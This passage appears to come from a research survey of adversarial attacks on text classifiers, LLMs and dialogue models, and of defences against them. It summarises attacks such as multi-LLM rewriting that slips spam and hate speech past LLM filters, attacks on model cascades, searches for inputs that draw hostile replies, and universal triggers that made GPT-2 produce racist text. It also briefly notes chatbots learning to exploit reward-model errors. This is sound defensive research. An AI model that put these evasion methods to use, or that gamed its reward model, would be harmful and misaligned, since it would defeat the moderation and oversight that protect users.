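A detector leaves the classifier as it is and tries to flag adversarial inputs. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot words that another model has substituted into a text. The detector works in three steps:

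1. ELECTRA gives each token a probability of being a replacement, and the detector masks the five most suspicious tokens.
2. It queries the victim model with the original input and the masked version.
3. If the confidence in the original prediction changes by more than about 0.3, it flags the input.

In one example, TextFooler or a similar attack replaced "fraud squad chief" with "hoax battalion leiter" in a news item about an email scam. BERT's prediction changed from Science/Technology to World, with 0.54 confidence. Masking the suspicious tokens restored the Science/Technology prediction, with 0.96 confidence.

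Zhu and colleagues tested the detector on BERT with AG News, IMDB and Yelp, using adversarial examples from TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler. On AG News, the detector scored a random TextFooler example higher than a random unedited input 98.4% of the time. With the threshold set to flag 10% of unedited inputs, it caught 97.5% of TextFooler's examples. At that threshold, if one input in 100 were adversarial, only about one in eleven flagged inputs would be adversarial.

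The detector also separated the stricter attack's examples from unedited AG News items 97.5% of the time, although those edits must pass much tighter checks on meaning and grammar. Unnatural wording is therefore probably not the only sign of an attack. Adversarial predictions also tend to be fragile, and masking a few words can reverse them.

An attacker who knew about the detector could exploit both signals, for example by running ELECTRA and rejecting any replacement it flags, or by continuing to edit until the victim model is confidently wrong. Zhu and colleagues did not test RTD-Guard against such an attacker, because they used a public collection of examples made against BERT without the detector.

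### Adversarial training for models that score text

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) gave the attacker much more power. They studied three kinds of model that assign scores instead of labels. A retriever finds passages relevant to a search query, a reranker puts those passages in order, and a reward model rates a chatbot's answers. Most attacks count as successful if an edited irrelevant passage ranks first or an edited bad answer outscores the good one. An attack that inserts sentences counts as successful if it raises the score of a good text.

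The combined training used typing errors and misplaced words, token swaps chosen with gradients, small changes to the word vectors, and inserted text. Each trained model was then tested with new attacks. One of these uses the trained model's own gradients, so the attacker has full access to the defended model, but the attack was not designed specifically to defeat the defence. The table gives attack success rates in percent before and after the combined training.

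| Model | Typing errors and misplaced words | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps from a masked language model | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever (BERT-sized) | 99.7 → 93.5 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 31.2 → 10.4 |
| Reranker (Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters) | 94.2 → 80.8 | 97.9 → 94.5 | 93.8 → 92.4 | 21.1 → 0.3 |
| Reward model (Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters) | 93.3 → 62.7 | 95.3 → 64.7 | 99.3 → 97.0 | 2.3 → 0.03 |

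The training helped least against swaps from a masked language model, which were the closest edits in the table to BERT-Attack and CLARE and the only kind not used in training. After training, the attack on the reward model took 83 steps on average, up from 49. But that many edits could have improved a bad answer, and the success criterion, which uses only the scores, would not detect this.

Training against one type of edit sometimes made another more effective. When the reranker trained only on typing errors and misplaced words, the success rate of inserted sentences rose from 21.1% to 23.0%. When it trained only on inserted text, the success rate of gradient-guided swaps rose from 97.9% to 100%. A defence's success against one attack is therefore weak evidence of general robustness.

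The success rates are high partly because the attacks could test 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps. Tamber and colleagues found that smaller limits make models look more robust than they are. Jin and colleagues' retrained BERT may also look more robust than it is, since TextFooler tests far fewer candidates.

Unlike certified training, the combined training largely preserved performance on standard tests. Average scores rose from 57.0 to 57.7 for the retriever and from 61.5 to 62.4 for the reranker, and fell from 63.3 to 62.9 for the reward model.

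Tamber and colleagues also tested the defended reward models against an opponent that adapts throughout: a chatbot being trained to earn high scores from the reward model. Such a chatbot can learn to exploit the reward model's errors instead of giving better answers. They trained one 8-billion-parameter Llama chatbot with an ordinary reward model and another with an adversarially trained one. A separate language model, acting as judge, preferred the second chatbot's answers in 46.3% of comparisons and the first's in 42.6%, with the rest tied. The difference is small but statistically significant.

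## Tests on large language models used as classifiers

A large language model (LLM) can classify text without fine-tuning. A developer writes a prompt that describes the task, lists the allowed answers and includes the text, then matches the model's reply to a label. This is called zero-shot classification if the prompt contains no solved examples. Because the LLM was not fine-tuned on one particular dataset, it may not share the shortcuts that BERT learned from Quora or MNLI.

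Researchers have tested whether the findings on BERT carry over to LLMs in three ways. Some replay adversarial examples saved from attacks on older models, which takes little compute but can overstate the LLM's robustness. Others rerun an attack on the LLM itself, which is closest to the original experiments but difficult through a commercial service. Others change the instruction and leave the text alone, which measures a different weakness, the LLM's sensitivity to changes in the instruction.

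Prompted LLMs can also be less accurate than fine-tuned classifiers on unaltered text. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, classified 83.1% of unaltered AG News items correctly, compared with about 94% for fine-tuned BERT. An LLM's errors on altered text therefore include many that it would also have made on the original.

### AdvGLUE: examples made against BERT and RoBERTa

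AdvGLUE is an adversarial version of GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, used 14 methods to alter texts from five of its tasks, which cover sentiment, paraphrase identification and NLI. They filtered the automated attacks' output in three steps:

1. They attacked fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models, and kept only the examples that fooled all three.
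2. They dropped any word-level example in which the attack had changed more than 15% of the words. For attacks that rewrote whole sentences, they kept the versions most similar to the original.
3. Five crowdworkers labelled each remaining example. It stayed in the set if at least four agreed and their label matched the original one.

The final test set has 4,978 examples, including some with distracting additions and some that people wrote.

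About 90% of the candidates failed the filters, mostly at the automatic steps, which removed 60% to 80% of all candidates. Of the rest, 30% to 40% failed because the crowdworkers disagreed with each other, and another 20% to 30% because they agreed on a different label. Human readers therefore rejected 50% to 70% of the examples they saw, or 10% to 28% of all candidates. These figures come from the paper's own breakdown, but its abstract attributes the failures to edits that changed the meaning or misled readers.

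Filtering reduced TextFooler's average success rate on MNLI from 61.5% to 1.6%, a larger drop than for most attacks. The rate for TextBugger, which mainly adds typing errors, fell from 69.4% to 8.9%. Readers can usually recognise a misspelled word, so typing errors are less likely to change the correct label.

*DecodingTrust* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on AdvGLUE with zero-shot prompts. The table compares them with fine-tuned models from 2021 and the best model on the public leaderboard in 2023. The figures are average accuracies in percent, but the two papers average the tasks slightly differently.

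| Model | Unaltered text | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (large) | 85.8 | 33.7 |
| RoBERTa (large) | 91.4 | 50.2 |
| DeBERTa (large) | 92.7 | 60.9 |
| Best leaderboard model, 2023 | 92.7 | 65.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.1 | 67.4 |
| GPT-4 | 88.3 | 78.4 |

GPT-4 was less accurate than the leaderboard model on unaltered text but nearly 13 points better on AdvGLUE. It still made simple errors, and in one case changing "experienced" to "skilled" reversed its classification of a text's sentiment. It also sometimes answered "neutral" when the prompt allowed only positive or negative, an error that a BERT classifier with two output labels cannot make. Warning GPT-4 about typing errors and replaced synonyms raised its score only from 78.2% to 78.4%.

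These scores are out of date, since newer models have superseded both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The 2023 comparison also favoured the GPT models, because Wang and colleagues had selected examples that BERT and RoBERTa misclassified. The examples did transfer to some other networks, such as ELECTRA, which scored only 41.7%, below the large RoBERTa. But a model that differs more from BERT may avoid these errors and make others.

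An LLM's training data may also have included the test items. The original GLUE sentences were public, and Wang and colleagues published a tenth of their altered data but kept the test set hidden. A later model could have learned the published items, so a high score on them would be weak evidence of robustness.

### AdvGLUE++: examples made against other LLMs

For a harder test, *DecodingTrust* ran five word-level attacks on three open chatbots, Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna, which have 7 to 13 billion parameters. The attacks needed a confidence score, but an LLM has no classification layer to supply one, so the paper used the probability that the model gives each allowed answer after the prompt. In an invented example, if a synonym lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.62 to 0.48, the attack has made progress even though the model may still answer "yes".

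The researchers then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the resulting examples, called AdvGLUE++. All figures in the table are percentages. The error rates for TextFooler and BERT-Attack are averages across tasks and include texts that GPT-4 might have misclassified without any edit.

| Examples made against | GPT-4 errors, TextFooler | GPT-4 errors, BERT-Attack | GPT-4 accuracy, whole set | GPT-3.5 accuracy, whole set |
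|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and RoBERTa (AdvGLUE) | 24.9 | 23.7 | 78.2 | 67.4 |
| Alpaca | 40.9 | 52.3 | 55.6 | 49.2 |
| Vicuna | 57.2 | 50.8 | 59.0 | 50.4 |
| StableVicuna | 28.9 | 38.8 | 63.3 | 59.7 |

The same attacks caused more errors when they generated examples against chatbots than against BERT and RoBERTa. Weak transfer is probably one reason GPT-4 did well on AdvGLUE. TextFooler's examples for older networks also transferred poorly to BERT. Alpaca may also be a better stand-in for GPT models because its developers trained it on answers from GPT-3.5.

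The other likely reason is that more of the AdvGLUE++ labels are wrong. *DecodingTrust* mentions no human filtering when it describes how the examples were made, and readers had rejected at least half of the AdvGLUE examples they checked. The paraphrase identification results are the most suspicious. On altered Quora pairs, GPT-4's accuracy was 92.2% with AdvGLUE but only 23.1% with the examples made against Alpaca, well below the 50% or so expected from guessing between two labels. GPT-3.5, which is weaker than GPT-4 on unaltered pairs, scored 24.6% on the examples made against Alpaca. Both models may have shared a serious weakness with Alpaca, but they may also have been right about many pairs whose labels were wrong because an edit had changed the meaning.

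AdvGLUE++ still tests GPT-4 on reused examples, from attacks that never queried it. The scores therefore don't measure how GPT-4 would perform against attacks that search for its own errors.

### Rerunning an attack on the LLM

TextFooler, BERT-Attack and CLARE all use the target model's confidence scores to rank words or edits. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues write in *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) that modern LLMs do not expose these scores. This is true of many commercial services but not of open models such as Llama-3-70B, which they ran on their own hardware. Attacking an LLM this way would also be expensive. At the rate TextFooler needed against BERT, 1,000 IMDB reviews would take more than a million queries.

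An attack that sees only labels avoids the need for confidence scores. *LBA* (2026) treats the problem as a search under a fixed budget of η queries:

maximise Q(x′, x), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x) and queries ≤ η,

where Q is higher for edited texts that are fluent and similar to the original. *PivotAttack* (2026) also uses only labels. It criticises older label-only attacks for searching too many possible texts, and organises its own search around "pivot words". The paper reports that zero-shot LLMs are highly vulnerable to the attack and describes fine-tuned LLMs as more robust. It also reports a higher success rate and fewer queries than earlier label-only attacks, so withholding confidence scores makes word-level attacks harder without preventing them.

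Sultana and colleagues replaced the word search with a group of LLMs that rewrite the whole text. For a spam message, their attack works as follows:

1. The target LLM classifies the message as spam.
2. A second LLM explains what probably led to that answer, such as an urgent offer.
3. A third turns the explanation into instructions for disguising the message.
4. A fourth rewrites the message, and a fifth scores how similar it is to the original.
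5. If the target still answers "spam" or the similarity is too low, the attack tries again, for up to eight rounds.

The same underlying model can be used for all these roles. The table gives success rates in percent on texts that the target had classified correctly. The fixed edits come from PromptAttack, an earlier method that prompts an LLM for typing errors, synonyms or paraphrases without adapting the request to each text.

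| Texts | Fixed edits, GPT-4o | Adaptive rewriting, GPT-4o | Adaptive rewriting, Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 1.0 | 51.5 | 63.5 |
| Other spam | 0.0 | 47.4 | 61.3 |
| Hate speech | 0.0 | 96.8 | 98.9 |
| Toxic comments | 0.0 | 75.0 | 86.0 |
| False political claims | 1.2 | 65.5 | 100.0 |

The near-zero results for fixed edits suggest that GPT-4o handles arbitrary synonyms and misspellings well, but they do not show that it would resist a search like TextFooler's for the most damaging replacements.

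The high rates for adaptive rewriting are harder to interpret, because an LLM judged the similarity and many rewrites probably changed the correct label. Sultana and colleagues read the rewrites and found that hate speech and toxic comments had become less aggressive, some false claims had acquired fictional settings, and spam had often lost its links and telephone numbers. A model that labels a softened comment harmless may be right. The spam results are more convincing because a spammer could put the contact details back, although that might also restore the original prediction.

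Newer models have replaced both GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, but there appears to be no published rerun of TextFooler, BERT-Attack or CLARE on a frontier model released in 2026. Most existing reruns use small models. For example, *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) used TextFooler and BERT-Attack on a version of Flan-T5 with only 250 million parameters. RL-Attack's lowest accuracies are also for a small model, BERT.

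### Changing the instruction instead of the text

*PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attacked the instruction rather than the texts. The attack searches for an edited instruction that causes as many errors as possible across the whole dataset, so one successful edit can affect every text the model classifies. The edits were mainly meant to imitate the typing errors and odd wordings of ordinary users, since an outsider who submits a text for classification usually can't change the developer's prompt.

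The study produced 4,788 adversarial prompts with seven methods, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack, for 13 datasets. Its measure is the relative loss of performance:

drop = 1 − (score with P′ / score with P).

Drops are measured relative to accuracy with the original instruction, so a fall from 90% to 60% with the edited instruction is a drop of 1 − 60/90 = 33%. Word-level attacks caused the largest average drops, 31% for TextFooler and 33% for BERT-Attack. The paper's introduction gives 39% for word-level attacks, which does not match its results. Typing errors caused drops of 17% to 21%.

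The average drop varied far more between models than between attacks. It was 69% for Vicuna, 51% for Llama 2, 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for GPT-4. UL2, an older Google model with 20 billion parameters, also dropped only 8%. Adding three solved examples to the prompt reduced the average drop from about 33% to 21%, probably because the model can infer the task from the examples even when the instruction is garbled.

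Kaijie Zhu and colleagues considered it too expensive to attack GPT-4 directly, so they tested it with the prompts made against ChatGPT. They acknowledge that weak transfer may explain GPT-4's robustness. Transfer was weak where they measured it, as TextFooler's prompts made against ChatGPT reduced the performance of UL2 and Flan-T5 by an average of only 3% to 4%.

In the human study, at least 85% of participants found the altered prompts acceptable, but the authors admit that some had changed meaning. An LLM that follows a changed instruction is not making an error. The models tested are also out of date. Sensitivity to wording depends on the task as well as the model, and *Which Words Matter Most in Zero-Shot Prompts?* (2025) suggests that prompt wording matters more on harder tasks.

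### Word order and PAWS

Most of the attacks above test for oversensitivity, not for the word-order errors that PAWS exposes. GPT-4's score of 92.2% on unaltered Quora pairs does not measure those errors either, because a model can use word overlap as a shortcut on those pairs.

The closest evidence in AdvGLUE comes from its hand-written CheckList items, which test negation and the order of events. The error rates on these items were 12.3% for GPT-4, 42.5% for GPT-3.5 and 83.7% for the large BERT model. However, there are few items, and they cover several tasks, not only paraphrase identification.

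Direct results for LLMs on PAWS are scarce. On the multilingual version, the small Llama 3 model that Michail and colleagues prompted made more than twice as many errors as their fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa. This shows that an LLM does not automatically handle word order well, but it is weak evidence about larger or newer models. Comparable scores for current frontier models, with the prompt stated, do not seem to be available. The PAWS pairs and their labels have been public since 2019 and may be in these models' training data, so newly written pairs would make a better test.

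### Larger models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether size alone makes a classifier harder to attack. They fine-tuned versions of the Pythia model with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and versions of Qwen2.5 with up to 14 billion. The attacks appended 10 or 25 tokens to each text instead of replacing words. One of them, GCG, chooses the tokens using the attacked model's gradients.

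Larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not others. On IMDB, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam classification, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. In a task that asked which of two words was longer, size made no clear difference. Results for Qwen2.5 were similarly mixed, with smaller differences between sizes.

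Larger models learned more from each adversarial example in training, but each example took more computing power to process. At every size tested, attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders did, so the attack success rate rose when both doubled theirs. The attackers' advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it could eventually reverse.

Evidence on word edits is more limited but more favourable to large models. Howe and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found larger models somewhat more robust to a substitution attack. Kaijie Zhu and colleagues found that larger versions of Llama 2 were usually more robust to altered instructions, with some exceptions. A larger model will therefore probably resist synonym attacks better, but not always.

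### More reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more steps. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more time to reason, without adversarial training. In many cases, the share of successful attacks fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, with important exceptions.

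Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that more inference-time compute can also make smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 more robust. But this assumes that attackers cannot see the intermediate reasoning steps. When the steps were visible, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computing at answer time does more to help a model resist attacks when the attacked input resembles its training data. If so, reasoning should help more against a fluent synonym swap than against a string of random tokens. That would benefit classification, but the evidence comes from a wide range of attacks, including attempts to make a model break its rules, and does not settle the question for synonyms.

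Extra reasoning does not always improve classification, even on unaltered text. In *TextReasoningBench*, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on AG News from 83.1% to 86.9% but lowered it on the TREC questions from 86.3% to 84.7%. A more elaborate method that explores several lines of reasoning reduced accuracy on AG News to 49.2%. A fair test would therefore compare altered and unaltered texts with the same amount of reasoning.

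### Compressed models

Developers often shrink an LLM to make it cheaper to run. Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, tested low-rank compression, which replaces an n × m weight matrix with two thinner ones that have r(n + m) weights in total, where r is the chosen rank. They compressed a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and tested them on sentiment, paraphrase and NLI examples from AdvGLUE++. Compression generally made the models more robust.

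Asante and colleagues measure robustness by how far accuracy falls when the text is altered. Suppose a full model falls from 85% to 55% and a compressed one from 60% to 50%. The compressed model's accuracy falls 20 points less, but it still misclassifies more of the altered texts. A smaller fall may therefore partly reflect lower accuracy on unaltered text.

The replayed examples could also make compressed models look more robust than they are. Alpaca is a fine-tuned version of the first LLaMA model, so examples that fooled it may also work well on LLaMA's successor, Llama 2. Compression changes the network, which might make these examples less effective without making the model harder to attack directly. Rerunning the attacks on the compressed models would show whether compression itself makes them more robust.

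### Cascades of small and large models

Some services save money by sending each text to a small model first and passing it to a larger model only if a decision module estimates that the first answer is unreliable. Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, attacked such cascades by appending two pieces of text, one aimed at the models that answer and the other at the decision modules.

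An attacker can make a cascade's decision module accept a wrong answer from the small model, so the text never reaches the larger model. The attacker can also make the module keep rejecting good answers, so the service pays for the larger model unnecessarily. Across 33 cascades, the attack reduced accuracy by up to 84.6% and raised token costs by up to 148.9%. The attack appended text instead of replacing words.

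However, the design could make old results on small classifiers relevant again. If the first model is a fine-tuned BERT, a synonym attack may only have to fool BERT and get past the decision module, because the text would then never reach the larger model.

Using several models in parallel can make attacks less successful. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, attacked LLMs that judge other models' answers, using a search that combines token edits with paraphrases. The attack succeeded 73.8% of the time against a small Gemma 3 model, but only 19.3% of the time against a committee of seven different models that voted on the answer. These attacks tried to insert instructions or manipulate the verdict, so the result may not hold for synonym swaps that preserve the correct label.

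## How attacks on dialogue models differ

A dialogue model writes a reply instead of choosing a label, and most messages have many acceptable replies. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* that such a model has no accuracy or error measure. They call the definition of an adversarial example for dialogue models an open problem.

A dialogue model can change its reply after an attack without making an error. In one example, a model trained on film discussions from Reddit received the message "Inside Out is really funny" and replied that it could not stop laughing. When the message had "Insde" for "Inside", the model replied that it "didn't really find it funny". A film fan could give either reply, whereas a sentiment classifier that changed its label after the same typing error would be wrong. The probability that the model assigns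 to one recorded human reply cannot replace a label either, because a different reply may mean much the same.

Researchers have therefore used several other tests of success. The table compares the two settings.

| | Attack on a classifier | Attack on a dialogue model |
|---|---|---|
| What the altered input must preserve | The correct label and, in stricter tests, the meaning | The meaning in some designs, nothing in others |
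| What the model outputs | One label from a fixed list, usually with a confidence | A text, which may differ each time |
| What counts as failure | A label that human readers would reject | A reply that changes when it should not, stays the same when it should change, matches a text the attacker chose, or is harmful |
| Who judges it | A program compares the prediction with the known label, and people may check that the label still holds | A similarity score, another model or human readers |
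| Whether earlier turns matter | No | Yes, because the same message can need different replies in different conversations |

Niu and Bansal warn that a small mistake early in a conversation can cause larger misunderstandings later, but most of the experiments test a single message and reply.

### Edits that should or should not change the reply

Henderson and colleagues measured how much small edits to a message changed a dialogue model's reply. They tested two models, using 20 sentences for each, and made 1,000 one-character edits and six paraphrases of each sentence. For the film model, the misspelled messages had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the originals, but the replies had only 0.67. For paraphrases, the figures were 0.84 and 0.64. The replies of a second model, trained on political discussions, changed less, with similarities of 0.85 for the paraphrases and 0.77 for the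 replies. Small edits therefore changed the replies, but these scores don't measure whether the new replies were worse.

Niu and Bansal compared the models' replies with human replies. Their main test uses technical-support chats about Ubuntu, an operating system. One F1 score measures how well the technical verbs in a model's reply, such as "install", match those in the human reply, and another does the same for technical nouns. The table gives the results for one of their two models, with F1 scores out of 100. The last column gives the cosine similarity between the model's replies to the original and altered chats.

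| Edit | Should the reply change? | F1, verbs | F1, nouns | Similarity of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.94 | 3.52 | – |
| Swap neighbouring words | No | 6.10 | 3.42 | 0.71 |
| Drop common function words | No | 5.49 | 3.44 | 0.50 |
| Replace words with paraphrases | No | 5.38 | 3.18 | 0.58 |
| Rewrite with a paraphrasing model | No | 4.25 | 2.48 | 0.40 |
| Add grammar errors | No | 5.60 | 3.09 | 0.58 |
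| Negate the verb | Yes | 6.06 | 3.42 | 0.69 |
| Replace a word with its antonym | Yes | 5.85 | 3.56 | 0.66 |

Paraphrasing lowered both F1 scores, a sign of oversensitivity. Negation and antonyms caused no significant change, which Niu and Bansal interpret as overstability. The last column supports this interpretation, since the replies changed more after a paraphrase than after a negation. But it also shows that the model did not just repeat its old reply when the message was negated. With F1 scores below 6, few replies shared technical words with the human reply even before the messages were changed, so negation could not lower the scores much.

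The two groups of edits differ in the same way as synonym attacks and the non-paraphrases in PAWS, but the type of edit alone decides whether the reply should change, because nobody labelled the individual cases. Some replies suit both versions, as "Which version are you using?" does for "I can install it now" and "I can't install it now". Crowdworkers also rated the paraphrasing model's rewrites an average of 3.26 out of 5, so some of the fall in F1 may come from lost content.

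Niu and Bansal then trained the model to correct both faults. For edits that should not change the reply, they added the altered chats to the training data with the original replies. For edits that should change it, they added a penalty,

max(0, 0.1 + log P(t | a) − log P(t | s)),

where t is the original reply, s the original chat and a the altered one. The penalty disappears only when the altered chat makes the old reply at least 10% less probable. After this training, the verb score on negated chats fell from 6.06 to 5.01, as intended.

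Training on all five meaning-preserving edits together also improved the model on unaltered chats. The verb score rose from 5.94 to 6.74, and crowdworkers preferred the new model's replies in 49% of comparisons and the old model's in 28%. Training on word-by-word paraphrases alone raised both F1 scores, but crowdworkers preferred the old model by 41% to 37%. Niu and Bansal note that crowdworkers can tell whether a reply sounds natural but are seldom experts on Ubuntu.

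A dialogue task with a definite outcome can be scored without deciding what a good reply would have been. In another of Niu and Bansal's experiments, two bots have private lists and must find the one entry that appears on both, by exchanging messages and making guesses. The bots succeeded 94% of the time. When Niu and Bansal replaced every word of the messages with random words, the bots still succeeded 82% of the time, because each could see the other's guesses. When the random messages kept the names of schools, companies and so on, the success rate was 95%. The bots evidently ignored everything in the messages except the names. Because the task has a definite outcome, this is stronger evidence of overstability than the Ubuntu scores.

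### Searching for an input that produces a chosen reply

In *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, He and Glass (2018) dropped the requirement that the input stay close to a real message, because a helpful assistant should not insult a user, whatever the user writes. They listed 1,000 hostile replies and used the victim model's gradients to search for inputs that would produce them. The victim models were small recurrent networks trained on Ubuntu chats, recorded telephone conversations (Switchboard) or film subtitles (OpenSubtitles).

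He and Glass's strictest test requires the model to produce exactly the target reply when it always picks the most probable next word. Dialogue systems often draw words at random according to their probabilities instead, so they also tested whether the target's average log-probability per word exceeded T, the model's average on human replies in the test data. In a harder version, every word had to exceed T. Both probability tests also required the input to be about as probable as an ordinary message. The table shows the percentage of hostile replies for which the search succeeded, using the stronger of two network designs.

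| Training data | Exact reply, most probable words | Average above T | Every word above T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 0 | 49.2 | 10.2 |
| Switchboard | 0 | 19.6 | 0 |
| OpenSubtitles | 6.6 | 60.8 | 9.8 |

The choice of test changes the Ubuntu result from 0% to 49.2%. He and Glass ran the same search on 500 replies that the Ubuntu model was known to give, and it found an input for 82.8% of them, so a weak search alone does not explain the 0%.

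The test shows that the model rates a hostile reply as highly, per word, as an ordinary one, but the 49.2% does not mean that users would often see such replies. On the Ubuntu data, T corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 51 per word. A four-word reply counts as five tokens, including the end marker, so its probability at the threshold is (1/51)⁵, or about one in 345 million. Any particular human reply is also very improbable, because there are so many possible replies. Many of the successful targets may be well above the threshold, but the percentages don't measure by how much.

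Rude training data explains only part of the result. OpenSubtitles contains many rude lines, but the Ubuntu chats are mostly friendly. More than 70% of the hostile replies that passed the harder test on Ubuntu never occur in its training data, even within a longer sentence. He and Glass suggest that the model builds them from familiar pieces. For example, Ubuntu users often write about "killing" a program. Training gives the model examples of what to say but none of what to avoid. An attacker still can't make the model produce whatever text they choose, as the search failed on all 500 random word sequences.

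In *Say What I Want*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) pursued a similar aim without access to the model's gradients. They trained a second network to write an input for any target reply, and tested it on a model trained on 2.5 million Twitter exchanges. The targets were ordinary replies, and an attempt succeeded if the model's reply was similar enough to the target. With a similarity threshold of 0.5 and up to 200 candidate inputs per target, the success rate was about 80% to 100%.

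That threshold is very low. For real Twitter replies of seven to ten words, the model's answers to the original human messages already had an average similarity of 0.566 to the target. The new inputs raised this to 0.726, and that increase is a better measure of what the attack achieved. A reply can also score high when its meaning differs from the target's. For the target "i'm just trying to be a good person", the model's reply began "i'm not" and still scored 0.952. A synonym attack uses the similarity score only as a filter, but here the score determines whether the attack succeeded, so an error in it can cause a failure to be counted as a success.

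Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a model attack "in the true sense", because the input need not resemble an original. Their results show that some input leads to a given reply, but not that a small change to an ordinary message would, so the method is better described as a search for possible replies than as a measure of brittleness.

### One phrase for many inputs

The same method can attack classifiers and text generators if the attacker adds words instead of replacing them. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a short phrase that would work on any input. If x is an input, ỹ the output that the attacker wants and L the loss, which is low when the model favours ỹ, the search looks for the phrase t that minimises

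the average over x of L(ỹ, f(t; x)),

where t; x means the phrase followed by the input. The search uses gradients, but anyone can reuse the finished phrase without access to the model.

The method stays the same across tasks, but the test of success changes with the type of output.

| Task | What the attacker wants | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | Positive reviews labelled negative | Predicted label | Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 86.2% to 29.1% |
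| NLI | Entailments labelled contradiction | Predicted label | 99.4% of entailments changed, after one added word |
| Answering "where" questions about a paragraph | A chosen place name | Exact match | 46.7% of answers matched |
| Continuing a text (GPT-2) | Racist content | People read 100 outputs | 63% contained an explicitly racist statement |

The question-answering system copies its answer from the paragraph, and the added phrase contains the chosen place name, so the attack can make the system give exactly that answer. GPT-2 continues whatever the user has written, so an attack cannot force the same sentence every time. Wallace and colleagues therefore aimed for content similar to a set of examples, and had to read the outputs to see whether the attack had worked. The attack phrase worked in 63% of outputs, and in 58% on a version of GPT-2 three times as large. An ordinary control word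 produced explicit racism in only 2%. With 100 outputs, the 63% figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the two versions may be equally vulnerable.

The classifier results are easier to explain than the GPT-2 result. The words that worked best in NLI are strongly associated with the label "contradiction" in the SNLI training data. The attack seldom changed other labels to entailment. Wallace and colleagues suspect that this is because models associate entailment with word overlap, and one fixed phrase can't increase the overlap in every pair. The GPT-2 phrase is nonsensical and has no comparable explanation.

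An added phrase can also change a text's correct label, which matters only for the attack on classifiers. Wallace and colleagues excluded sentiment words from their search for this reason. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, tried to make the phrases more natural and cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to as low as 4%. But the phrases they show are openly hostile, and a reader could reasonably call a review that begins with an insult negative or mixed. Repeating one plainly negative word three times reduced accuracy to 38%. For GPT-2, there is no need to check whether the phrase changed the meaning of the user's text, because racist outputs are unacceptable either way.

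Naturalness helps hide the edit from readers in a synonym attack, but in dialogue it also indicates whether an ordinary user might get the harmful reply by accident. When He and Glass required inputs to resemble ordinary messages, the success rate on their harder test fell from 29.4% to 9.8% for OpenSubtitles and from 16.7% to 10.2% for Ubuntu. Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, went further by requiring the attacking turn to be fluent, relevant and coherent with the conversation. A filter that looks for garbled text would miss such a turn. This requirement also makes the earlier turns part of the test, since a message that is natural in one conversation can be out of place in another.

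### Attacking a classifier that judges replies

Some attacks on classifiers let the attacker write new text that need not resemble an existing example. In *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied classifiers that tell human replies from machine-written ones and could serve as automatic judges of dialogue quality. Their attacker is a dialogue model trained by reinforcement learning to write replies that the classifier labels as human. The correct label for each reply is certain because a machine wrote it, so the attack avoids the doubtful labels of synonym attacks.

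The researchers alternated between training the attacker and retraining the classifier on the replies of every attacker so far. Early attackers fooled the classifier with ungrammatical text that it had never seen. Later ones had to produce more human-like text, and after about 30 rounds the classifier's accuracy stayed above 75%. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of a classifier trained in the ordinary way on replies from DialoGPT, a dialogue model from Microsoft. The training did not use GPT-3, a larger language model.

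| Source of the machine replies | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest trained attacker | 51.8 | 85.3 |
| DialoGPT, random sampling | 45.8 | 69.5 |
| GPT-3, most probable words | 69.9 | 85.7 |
| GPT-3, random sampling | 46.0 | 62.6 |
| Copies of an earlier turn | 97.7 | 96.7 |

The classifier learns to pick the human reply from a pair, so guessing would presumably give 50% accuracy. The ordinary classifier scored slightly below 50% on replies sampled from DialoGPT and GPT-3. Adversarial training helped against both models, but less than it did against the trained attackers.

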